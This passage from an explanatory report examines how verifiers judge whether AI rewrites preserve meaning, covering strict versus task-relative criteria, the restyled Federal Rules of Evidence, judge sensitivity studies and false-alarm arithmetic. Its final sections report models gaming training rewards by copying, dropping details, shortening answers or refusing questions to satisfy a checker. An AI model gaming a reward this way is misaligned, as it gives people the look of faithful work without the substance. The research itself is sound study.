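Nearly all of the difference came from the criterion. The extra steps barely changed the results with the factual prompt, and they produced more false alarms with the strict criterion. The factual criterion reduced false alarms but let more errors through. GPT-5-mini missed 60 to 67 faulty answers under it, compared with 13 to 15 under the strict one. Weak judges can apply the permission too broadly. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral-7B's answers, the factual prompt cut its false alarms from 65 to 2 but raised the number of faulty answers it missed from 43 to 117.

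### Removing the additions

In a further experiment, Valjakka and colleagues kept the strict prompt but changed the answers. They took 140 answers that two annotators had both called sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core answer, without adding or altering any words. They discarded two failed extractions, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16.

GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9 percent of the full answers but only 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went from accepted to flagged. The additions therefore seem to cause a large share of the false alarms. Some of the drop could come from length alone, since judges and annotators also agreed less often on longer answers. Additions can't explain all the false alarms, because GPT-5-mini still flagged nearly a quarter of the shortened answers.

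The effect is probably smaller in rewriting. A reference answer may be a single word, so almost any full sentence adds something to it, whereas a source document already contains most of what a faithful rewrite should contain. An addition can also be true without being permitted. The definition of ambient temperature is true for both clients with the pump manual, but only one of them wanted it. Valjakka and colleagues limit their argument to question answering and accept that strict faithfulness to the source can be the right target for summaries.

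### How much do legitimate rewrites add?

Plain-language summaries of medical research are closer to ordinary rewriting. For *PlainQAFact*, annotators with biomedical training compared 2,740 sentences from 200 such summaries with the abstracts of the same studies. They labelled 1,213 sentences (44 percent) as explanations that introduced new content and the rest as simplifications of the abstract. The studies' authors had written both texts, so it's reasonable to treat the additions as legitimate.

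A strict verifier should flag fewer than 44 percent of the sentences, because the annotators matched 417 of the explanations to something in the abstract. The other 796 had no match and make up 29 percent of all the sentences. This figure is rough, because agreement on what counted as an explanation was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43), and the researchers chose the 200 most readable summaries they could find, which may contain more explanations than most. If the figure is close to right, a strict verifier that made no reading mistakes would still flag more than one in four sentences of an accurate text.

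A client could try to prevent this by permitting definitions, background and examples, but that would cover only about half of the explanations. The annotators classified 533 as background, 82 as definitions and 10 as examples. Another 512 dealt with methods or results, and 76 fitted none of these categories. Some of the sentences about methods and results may repeat details from the full study that the authors knew but the condensed abstract omits. A verifier that had only the abstract could not check this.

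*PlainQAFact* also includes an automatic verifier that uses questions to check both texts. The researchers tested how well it separated the original summaries from versions that GPT-4o had made false, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Using only the abstract, it scored 94.8 on simplifications but 72.7 on explanations. Its score on explanations rose to 81.0 when it could also search medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. Outside references can help a verifier decide whether an added explanation is true, but they don't show whether the client wanted it.

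### Why lists of permitted edits stay incomplete

One answer is to write down every permitted edit in advance. The 2011 restyling of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what federal courts may admit as evidence, was one of the most careful attempts to define the limits of a rewrite. Judges, lawyers and a professor of legal writing spent about three years rewriting them in clearer English without changing the rules' effect.

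The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Symposium on the Restyled Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) reproduces the official text and the committee's note on it. The committee intended the changes to be "stylistic only" and treated a change as substantive if it met any of four conditions:

1. Under existing practice in any circuit (a region with its own federal appeals court), it could lead to a different result on whether evidence is admissible.
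2. Under existing practice in any circuit, it could change the procedure for deciding that, such as when a lawyer must object.
3. It would restructure a rule in a way that altered how courts and litigants think and argue about admissibility.
4. It would alter a "sacred phrase", one so familiar that changing it would disrupt practice, such as "unfair prejudice".

Few people who ask a model to tidy a document will write a definition this exact, and even this one can't be applied by comparing only the old and new texts. The conditions on results and procedure depend on how courts in every circuit had been reading the old words. The condition on sacred phrases rules out even a perfect synonym, because the committee wanted to keep the wording as well as the meaning.

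The committee considered "shall" ambiguous because it can mean "must", "may" or something else, so it replaced the word according to the context and the established interpretation of each rule. A preliminary question that "shall be determined by the court" became one that the court "must decide", while rules that "shall be construed" to secure fairness became rules that "should be construed" that way. A verifier that checks for changes in commitment might flag either edit, and it couldn't determine which was right from the grammar of "shall".

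The new version of Rule 105 appears to add a condition. The old version required a judge to limit the use of certain evidence "upon request", and the new one requires it "on timely request". The committee's note calls the changes to this rule stylistic only. Under the committee's definition, a change is stylistic only if no circuit would have given a different result for a late request. A reader can't determine that from the two versions of the rule alone.

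### Mistakes that the committee found late

Even people who knew the definition and the case law let substantive changes into the draft. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 22-23* (2010) describe several that were found only after the committee had approved the draft for publication.

Under the old Rule 103(a), a party could challenge a ruling on appeal if "a timely objection or motion to strike appears of record". The draft put this into the active voice, so that "the party" had to object. A member of the public pointed out that when several parties are in the same position, one party's objection protects all of them, but the draft seemed to require each to make its own. The committee changed "the party" to "a party". Changing passive voice to active is usually safe, but here it nearly took away some parties' right to complain of an error.

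Another draft rule referred to a defendant's request that the jury not be "present" at a hearing. Committee members noticed that the old rule allowed a judge to hold a hearing with the jury in the room but unable to hear it. A third draft provided that a court "may" admit certain evidence where the old text had "shall", and the committee concluded that this, too, had changed the substance.

Committee members sometimes disagreed about what mattered. The draft of Rule 103(d) left out some examples of how a jury might learn of inadmissible evidence. One member found the examples useful and supported a public comment asking for their return, but others thought an incomplete set could mislead, and the examples stayed out. The committee had a definition of substantive change, but members still had to judge particular edits, and a proposed change would fail if a significant minority of them considered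 it substantive.

Other clients have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They can easily decide whether they like a definition once they see it, but would struggle to predict every definition, cut and conversion a model might produce.

Which edits are acceptable can also depend on the reader. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, ran three experiments in which about 200 people each read summaries of scientific papers at different levels of difficulty. The simplest summaries generally worked best for readers who knew little about the topic. Readers who knew more got no such benefit and were more likely to skip parts of the simplest versions. In two of the experiments, those versions also left out details. A cut that helps a newcomer may therefore only deprive a better-informed reader of information, and a client who asks for "a version for the general public" hasn't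 said which of these readers it is for.

### What should count as a reason to flag?

Some verifiers flag everything the source doesn't support, while others try to flag only what the task didn't permit. There are good arguments for both approaches.

The strict approach needs only the two texts. The client doesn't have to foresee every edit, and the verifier doesn't have to guess what the client would have liked. Its mistakes are also easier to correct. The client can approve a welcome definition in a few seconds if a strict verifier flags it, but when a more tolerant verifier wrongly assumes that a change was welcome, the mistake goes unnoticed unless a careful reader catches it, as one did with Rule 103(a). A large permitted change may also lose some content. Pauli and colleagues, who argue that evaluators must take the requested style into account, accept that a radical style shift can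 count against content preservation, though less than an unrelated error.

The task-relative approach addresses the client's actual question. Someone who asked for explanations doesn't need a warning about each one, and those warnings make it easier to overlook the one "will" that matters. The agreement among Pauli and colleagues' raters suggests that people can apply this standard fairly consistently when they know the task. A strict verifier that checks only for support would miss deletions. It would also accept an exact synonym for "unfair prejudice", although the committee had ruled out such a substitution.

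The task-relative approach is better for changes that the brief lists. In the example with 50 legitimate changes, if the source supported none of the ten permitted content changes, a strict verifier that ignored the brief would flag all ten and raise 12 false alarms instead of 8.

Unlisted changes are harder to judge because "not licensed" can mean either that the client didn't mention a change or that the client would have refused it. Suppose the model in the example also made two unauthorised content changes, so that there are eight unlisted changes, six of them legitimate. Flagging all eight catches both unauthorised changes but raises six false alarms, while accepting all eight misses both. Flagging is better if missing one unauthorised change is worse than checking three legitimate ones. That is very likely true of a safety manual but may not be true of a newsletter.

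Whichever policy it follows, a verifier can correctly report that an added definition isn't in the source and that the brief doesn't mention it, but it has no grounds for reporting that the definition is unauthorised.

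## Do verifiers that tolerate rewording miss real changes?

Many verifiers that tolerate rewording also miss real changes, especially changes to how strongly a claim is worded. In two studies from 2026, model judges that accepted most harmless edits also accepted many planted changes. But some judges missed far more of these changes than others that were equally tolerant, so tolerance alone can't explain the misses.

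### How the two errors are linked

Suppose a verifier grades each rewrite of the pump manual from 0 (nothing changed) to 10 and flags any grade at or above a cut-off. It gives three faithful rewordings 1, 2 and 4, and three altered versions 3, 6 and 8. A cut-off of 3 catches every altered version but also flags the faithful rewording graded 4. A cut-off of 5 clears that rewording but misses the altered version graded 3. As long as the grades of faithful and altered rewrites overlap, no cut-off can prevent both kinds of error.

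The notes in *FACTWASH* show a similar trade between different checks. A human judged that 20 of the 44 real notes had lost something important, such as a hedge or the name of the person who made a claim. These counts follow from the reported results of two model judges and a program that relies mainly on word lists:

| Check | Sound notes flagged (of 24) | Bad notes missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
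| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 1 | 10 |
| Word-list program | 7 | 1 |

On another 46 notes, phrased unusually to defeat the word lists, the program missed 11 of the 26 bad notes and Haiku missed two. Neither raised a false alarm. At least on some texts, then, one verifier can catch more changes than another without being less tolerant of rewording.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used two model judges to screen pairs of product reviews that were meant to differ in only one respect. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 88 percent of reviews in which only neutral words had been replaced with synonyms, but also 58 to 68 percent of reviews in which a planted phrase made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker. The stricter judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 71 to 72 percent of the synonym edits and 18 percent of the planted changes. Both usually rejected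 reversed opinions, so the more tolerant judge mainly missed changes in strength.

Some of Qwen's extra rejections had little to do with meaning. It reported a drop in fluency in 21 percent of the synonym edits, compared with 11 to 12 percent for gpt-oss-120b. If Qwen checked only meaning, its greater sensitivity might come with fewer extra rejections.

### Two measures instead of one

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two abilities separately. They sort edits into those that should leave a judge's verdict alone and those that should change it. If J(x) is the verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the text after an edit, the two measures are:

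- Invariance: S = the probability that J(x) = J(T(x)) when the edit should not matter
- Sensitivity: R = the probability that J(x) ≠ J(T(x)) when the edit should matter

When a verifier accepts an unchanged copy of the source, S is the share of harmless edits it also accepts, and R is the share of real changes it flags. Its false alarm rate is 1 − S, and its miss rate is 1 − R.

The task determines which edits should matter. A more formal tone should not matter when the judge is checking a claim against its evidence, but it should when the judge is checking tone.

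Both numbers are necessary because a useless judge can still get a moderate average. A judge that always gives the same verdict, regardless of the text, misses every change, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit, however trivial, has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5. Giving more weight to one measure doesn't solve the problem. If S counts for 80 percent of the score, the judge that never changes its verdict gets 0.8.

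Real judges can have the same average for opposite reasons, as two of Godbole and Jia's evaluators did. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) had already tested judges in both directions when Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, earlier work had not measured sensitivity. In one test, judges looked for rule violations in 32 records of AI agents at work. Another model had edited 16 of the records to introduce violations and 16 to make them comply with the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each classified 26 records correctly. Opus missed five violations and raised one false alarm, while Gemini missed two and raised four. With so few records, these differences could be due to chance.

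### Scientific claims and their evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They had a model make small edits to sentences from scientific writing, each paired with its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim without widening it, such as by changing "may improve" to "improves". A third group changed only the formatting, formality or clause order.

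Three people compared each edited sentence with its original without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Their majority view matched the intended effect for 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits, and only those went into the test. So did 96 of the 190 edits intended to be harmless. The judges then graded how well the claims fitted the evidence, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts with a cut-off. They chose each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90, which made the judges' sensitivity easier to compare:

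| Judge | S | R | R for wider scope | R for greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
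| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits (S) but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have mattered (R). Even the best judge missed more than two in five of the edits that should have mattered. The high S partly reflects how the researchers chose the cut-offs, so the low R is more informative. Nemotron and DeepSeek had the same S, but Nemotron's R was almost twice as high.

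The grading method probably lowered R. A judge may have lowered its grade slightly for a stronger claim, but the verdict changed only if the grade crossed the cut-off. GLM's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, which limited its ability to register small differences. Random variation may also explain some of Haiku's changed verdicts, since it gave the same grade only 41 percent of the time when it graded the same item twice.

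The task also differs from checking a rewrite, because the judges assessed claims against evidence and didn't have to list what had changed between two versions. Comparing the versions directly may be easier. Belem and colleagues found that older models that scored the certainty of each text separately gave almost everything a high score and often missed shifts the researchers had introduced on purpose. They therefore asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts expressed more certainty. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. But GPT-5.4-mini is much newer than the models that scored texts separately, so the side-by-side comparison may not account for all of the improvement.

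The harmless edits in Chen and colleagues' test were also easier to tolerate than a full paraphrase, since each made one kind of surface change and kept the length nearly constant. The researchers had planned to include two kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed too often about whether they were harmless. In a batch of 46 sentences with these edits, one annotator thought 32 of the edits changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never did. One of the dropped kinds explained a term already in the sentence, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", and was the kind most like the pump manual's definition of ambient temperature. A judge could therefore score well on S here and still flag that definition or a thorough rewording.

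### Lost hedges

All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than greater strength, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.19. The size of the edits doesn't explain it, since both kinds typically changed a sentence's length by about 5 percent. The results for each type of edit are more useful than the two averages:

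| Edit | Kind | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Single observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |

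The two kinds overlap, because judges noticed a missing condition more often than a widened population. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results fit slightly better with a division between edits to explicit limits on a claim, such as its conditions or population, and edits to words of certainty and degree. Under either division, judges were worst at noticing a lost hedge, the change that turns the pump's "may" into "will".

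People found these changes much easier to judge. The three annotators agreed on 89 percent of strength edits and 90 percent of scope edits, so human disagreement alone can't explain the judges' low sensitivity to strength. Belem and colleagues found low agreement on certainty, but their annotators compared ordinary rewrites that could differ in several ways, whereas Chen and colleagues' edits each made one deliberate change. The agreement measures also differ, because the 89 and 90 percent figures aren't corrected for chance agreement.

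A model can also detect that a claim has become stronger but rate the change as unimportant. Chen and colleagues at first used a model to screen the edits before people saw them. It rejected all 12 strength edits in one set, with notes acknowledging that each sentence had changed but dismissing the change as unimportant. Keeping this screen would have removed the edits that models tend to dismiss and made every judge look more sensitive.

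### The same change inside a reworded passage

Kaliutau tested a situation closer to ordinary editing, using 80 short English passages from a public dataset of model-written text. In each passage, Kaliutau planted one change of commitment. Forty changed a modal expression (as "may" becomes "will"), 29 changed a frequency or quantity, and 11 changed how precise a figure was. The judges then assessed each change under three conditions:

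1. Bare edit: the passage was identical to the source except for the planted change.
2. Reworded passage: Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence but copied the altered sentence exactly. Its instructions were to preserve all the other claims and qualifications.
3. Checklist: the judges saw the same reworded passages, but the prompt told them to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, as well as whether something was possible or necessary. It also told them to reject changed certainty and added or dropped claims, even when the gist was the same.

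For each altered passage, the judges saw the source and decided whether the passage preserved its meaning. Each prompt also included two controls: the source with a heading added, which the judges should accept, and an outright denial of the source, which they should reject.

These are the numbers of altered passages that each judge wrongly accepted, out of its usable answers:

| Judge | Bare edit | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
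|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

All four judges missed far more planted changes when the surrounding text was reworded, even though the altered sentence was identical. Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, the increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek. No passage went from accepted as a bare edit to rejected after rewording. Even for GLM, 17 passages switched from rejected to accepted. If switches were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all 17 going the same way would be about 1 in 65,000.

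Thirty-six of the 960 planned answers were missing or unusable, and five of the eight comparisons (there were two for each judge) had fewer complete pairs than the minimum Kaliutau had set in advance. But even if every missing answer had gone against the result, all eight differences would have kept their direction.

One source passage said "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own because it changed the claim. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek accepted it, describing the edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that didn't alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage and cited the change in frequency.

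A loose but consistent standard can't explain those verdicts, because it would also have accepted the bare edit. Perhaps the judge notices a single changed word when everything else is identical, but compares the overall message when the whole passage is reworded. The rewording was heavy. Excluding the altered sentence, the typical rewrite scored only 0.19 against its source on the measure of shared words, where 1 means identical.

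Some judges apparently did not notice the change. None of Gemma's 61 explanations for wrongly accepting a reworded passage contained both the original word and its replacement, compared with 13 of Qwen's 27 and 8 of DeepSeek's 60. This is only a rough guide, since an explanation can describe a change without quoting it or use the same words for something else.

### Other changes in the rewrites

Some of the rewritten passages contained changes of content besides the planted one. In Kaliutau's study, a reader who didn't know the judges' verdicts reviewed 24 of the passages and found another possible change of content in 20. One rewrite, for example, also turned a tentative inference about galaxies into a firm one.

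These extra changes don't justify accepting the passages, since most were further reasons to reject them. But they make the cause of the increase less certain, because Kaliutau's comparison measures the effect of the whole rewrite, including any new errors, rather than the effect of new wording alone. In a few cases the surrounding text may also have softened the planted change. One rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception, which made the strength of the claim unclear. The planted change was still clear in 22 of the 24 passages, so such softening probably explains only a small part of the increase.

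The extra changes matter more for the checklist, because a judge using it may have rejected a passage for a change other than the planted one. In the example about familiarity, DeepSeek flagged both the changed frequency and a broader final claim. The fall from 60 accepted passages to 1 therefore shows that DeepSeek became much more likely to reject altered rewrites, but not that it found the planted change every time.

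The judges in both studies were also mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger judges might miss fewer changes. Gemma judged its own rewrites, and Kaliutau used only one rewriting model and one set of prompts. Both studies used planted changes, so neither shows how many changes a verifier would miss in everyday use.

### Would the checklist accept a faithful paraphrase?

The most important gap in Kaliutau's study is that none of the passages judges were supposed to accept had been reworded. The acceptable control was the source with a heading added. A judge that accepts it can ignore a heading, but might still reject a faithful paraphrase, because a paraphrase may share few phrases with its source and many meaning checks penalise low word overlap.

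Three judges accepted every heading control when they used the checklist, but GLM rejected 8 of 77, compared with 4 of 78 without it. The increase is small enough to be chance, though it is a reason to check whether the checklist causes more false alarms on real paraphrases.

A crude program that ignored headings and rejected any passage whose remaining text differed from the source by a single word would have passed this test. It would have caught all 80 altered passages, accepted all 80 heading controls and rejected every denial, beating all four judges with the checklist. It would also have rejected every faithful paraphrase. The judges with the checklist probably behave more sensibly than that, but Kaliutau's results can't rule out that they improved partly by rejecting heavily reworded text in general. Kaliutau recommends adding valid full paraphrases to future tests to measure how many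 of them judges with the checklist reject.

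## What does a warning mean when most changes are legitimate?

When drift is rare, most warnings are false alarms, even if the verifier is fairly accurate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a set of manuals and 20 of them are unauthorised. The verifier catches 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980. That gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so about 16 percent of the 116 warnings are correct.

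The share of warnings that are right is called precision. If π is the share of changes that are unauthorised, d the share of those that the verifier catches, and f the share of legitimate changes that it flags, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With d at 90 percent and f at 10 percent, precision depends heavily on π:

| Unauthorised changes per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
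|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

When a developer tests this verifier on equal numbers of good and bad changes, nine in ten of its warnings will be right. On manuals where 2 percent of the changes are unauthorised, only one warning in six will be right.

The warnings are still informative. A flagged change is about eight times as likely to be unauthorised as a change picked at random, and only 2 of the 884 accepted changes are unauthorised. Cutting false alarms would raise precision far more than catching more unauthorised changes. Catching all 20 would raise it only to 17 percent, whereas flagging 1 percent of legitimate changes instead of 10 percent would raise it to 65 percent.

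The 2 percent is invented, because no study gives a general rate of drift. The error rates are not especially pessimistic, since at the average rates Godbole and Jia measured for GPT-4-turbo, precision on the 1,000 changes would be only 10 percent.

### Rare drift is hard to measure

Someone who knows both error rates can work back from the number of warnings to the amount of drift:

estimated share of drift = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

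In the example, this gives (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2 percent, which is correct. But if the user believes that the false alarm rate f is 11 percent when it is 10, the estimate drops to 0.8 percent and misses more than half of the drift.

Godbole and Jia tried this kind of correction on texts from six models. They measured an evaluator's error rates on one model's texts and used them to correct its estimates for the other five. When they measured those rates on the model with the fewest unsupported claims, the estimates for one set of news summaries were off by an average of 65.6 percentage points, up from 4.5. That model had produced too few unsupported claims to show how well the evaluator caught them. A team whose rewriting model rarely changes the source's content will have the same trouble measuring how well its verifier catches changes.

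Verifiers also disagree more when errors are rare. Godbole and Jia compared the claims their two best evaluators flagged and found less agreement on datasets where under a quarter of the claims were unsupported. When real errors are scarce, most flags are false alarms, and two verifiers can easily raise different ones. If two verifiers like the one in the example made independent errors, they would flag 206 changes between them, but both would flag only 26 of those.

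### From changes to documents

Many users want a verdict on a whole document, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of changes in it. If a faithful rewrite contains 40 legitimate changes and the verifier has a 2 percent chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55 percent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), assuming independent errors. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require a verifier that wrongly flags only about one legitimate change in 780.

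The user may then learn very little from a flag. Suppose that each of 100 documents contains 40 legitimate changes, that five of them also contain one unauthorised change, and that the verifier catches 90 percent of unauthorised changes. It will flag about 53 of the 95 faithful documents and nearly all of the other five. Only 8 percent of the flagged documents contain an unauthorised change, compared with 5 percent of all documents.

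Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A verifier that wrongly flags one unit conversion will probably flag the next one too. If the 40 changes formed eight groups of five, and the verifier flagged either all or none of each group, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the document would fall to 15 percent. If it flagged either all 40 or none, the chance would be 2 percent. The average number of false alarms per document is 0.8 in every case, so clustering leaves more documents without false alarms but puts more false alarms in each of the rest.

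An average false alarm rate can also hide a systematic cause. If the brief omits the client's request for metric units, a strict verifier may flag every manual that contains a conversion, even if it rarely raises false alarms elsewhere.

Missed changes also add up across a summary. On one set of summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries containing at least one such sentence by up to 29.8 points.

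### Human reviewers

At three minutes per warning, checking the 116 warnings in the first example takes just under six hours, about five of them spent on false alarms. Checking all 1,000 changes would take 50 hours. So even with a precision of 16 percent, the verifier saves most of the checking time, and a reviewer who reads every warning carefully will find 18 of the 20 unauthorised changes.

A reviewer who has just dismissed dozens of false alarms may not check every warning. If they check only half, they will find about nine of the unauthorised changes. A less sensitive verifier that caught 60 percent of unauthorised changes and flagged 1 percent of legitimate ones would raise only about 22 warnings, 12 of them correct. A reviewer who read all 22 would find more unauthorised changes than one who read less than two-thirds of the longer list.

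Nobody seems to have measured how accumulating false alarms affect the attention reviewers give to warnings about rewritten text. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a tiring reviewer who approves or blocks an AI agent's actions, and presents the results as a reason to run a study with people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes a formality once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper shows how many false alarms it takes before a reviewer stops reading the warnings.

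There is some evidence that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### Automatic pipelines

Some pipelines have no reviewer. If a program undoes every flagged change in the first example, it removes 18 unauthorised changes and 98 legitimate ones. Some of these reversals may leave the text worse than both the source and the rewrite. For example, a manual could end up giving one temperature in Celsius and the next in Fahrenheit.

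A pipeline can instead rerun the model until the verifier accepts the whole document. With a 55 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a model that always produces faithful rewrites would need 2.2 attempts on average, and 17 percent of documents would still fail after three. Those figures assume the attempts are independent. If the verifier flags an added definition every time, the pipeline will reject each version until the model leaves the definition out. The client then receives a rewrite without the definition they requested, and no warning that anything is missing.

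No study seems to have measured how often pipelines undo requested edits in these ways. The arithmetic shows the losses could be large, but real pipelines may have safeguards that reduce them.

### Filters on training data

Developers also reword training text, because a model can learn more from varied versions of a good text than from the same version repeated. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a large language model, describes using a model to rephrase knowledge-rich texts in different styles and from different perspectives, working through long documents one segment at a time. A fidelity check then compared the meaning of each rephrased passage with that of its source, as "an initial quality control step".

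Varying the wording seems to have helped. Kimi Team trained an early version of the model on the same material in three ways and tested it on factual questions. Its accuracy was 23.8 percent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over one rephrasing, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rephrasings.

A filter that mistakes heavy rewording for a change in meaning would remove some of this variety and keep the near-copies. This is a reasonable worry because many meaning checks penalise low word overlap. But Kimi Team's account of the fidelity check gives no threshold, rejection rate or false alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

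An older experiment suggests the effect can be small. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model to filter news summaries, keeping the 60 percent it judged to follow from their articles. They then trained one summariser on the filtered set and another on the full set. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article was almost the same for both, at 69.2 and 68.9 percent respectively.

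However, the filter was probably too lenient to be a good test. Human raters judged only 23.6 percent of a sample of the collection's own summaries to be fully supported. If the training set was similar, most of the summaries that passed the filter contained something unsupported. Raters found 31.3 percent of the summaries from the model trained on filtered texts fully supported, against 27.3 percent for the other model, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment also measured what a model wrote after training, not how closely the filtered texts followed their sources. Nobody seems to have counted the faithful rewrites that such a filter removes.

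### Training rewards

A verifier has more influence when its verdict is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the model then learns to write whatever the verifier accepts. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) rewarded a summariser both for writing summaries that an entailment classifier accepted and for covering the important content.

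Roit and colleagues later trained summarisers mainly on an entailment reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the version with the lighter penalty, human raters judged 56.6 percent of summaries fully supported, up from 27.3 percent. The share of words taken from the article rose from 68.9 to 75.0 percent, and the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words. Roit and colleagues concluded that the model had not resorted to copying, because copied runs of words remained short.

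The model had partly learned to include less information. In a related case, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the entailment verdict changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as what two people had been arrested for. The smallest model they tested shortened its summaries to half the usual length.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer copying when models answered questions from supplied passages. The models were trained with a reward equal to the share of their sentences that a checker judged to be supported by the passages. Training raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's text from 38.8 to 72.8 percent and shortened its average answer from 74 words to 14. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of expected short answers in its text fell from 45.5 to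 27.6 percent.

Pham and colleagues explain the incentive with a short formula. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share it accepts among those the model wrote itself, then

reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

As long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than the model's own, each extra copied sentence raises the reward. False alarms on faithful paraphrases widen that gap, but copying would raise the reward even without them. In a separate collection of answers, human annotators found 12.2 percent of the models' own sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of copied ones. If the checker agreed with the annotators on every sentence, a model that copied 40 percent of its sentences would score 0.919, and one that copied all of them would score 0.981.

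Simple penalties only changed how the model earned its reward. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model refused to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. A reward that scored each sentence separately and gave no credit for copied or empty ones worked better. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the error rate in the models' own sentences and increased the number of supported ones. This reward would need care in a rewording task, where a model should sometimes leave a dosage instruction exactly as it is.

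Rewording makes copying even easier, because an unchanged source passes any sensible test of faithfulness. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained small models to reword web pages as training data, using this reward:

reward = 3 × (quality of rewrite − quality of source) + meaning + structure + length

A separate model scored quality. Each of the last three terms was 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The meaning test required a BERTScore of at least 0.65. An exact copy scores 3, because it passes all three tests without improving quality. A rewrite that passes all three and gains one point of quality scores 6. Yu and Xiong didn't train a version without the quality term, because they expected that it "would simply learn to copy".

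With that term, the model kept rewording. Its rewrites had an average similarity to the source of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a model that had only received instructions, and paraphrasing was its most common operation in a sample of 100 rewrites. The pass mark of 0.65 probably helped too, because the reward for meaning didn't increase above it and about two-thirds of the rewrites from the model without this training already reached it.

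A pass mark this low also lets changes in meaning through. In one source, a job candidate answers a programming question with "i THINK" and a result. The rewrite gives the same result without the hedge, and Yu and Xiong present it as an example of improved quality. The answer was correct, so dropping the hedge did little harm, but it was the same kind of change as turning "may" into "will". The scoring also allowed larger losses, because a rewrite that gained a point of quality but failed the meaning test would score 5, which is more than a copy would score.

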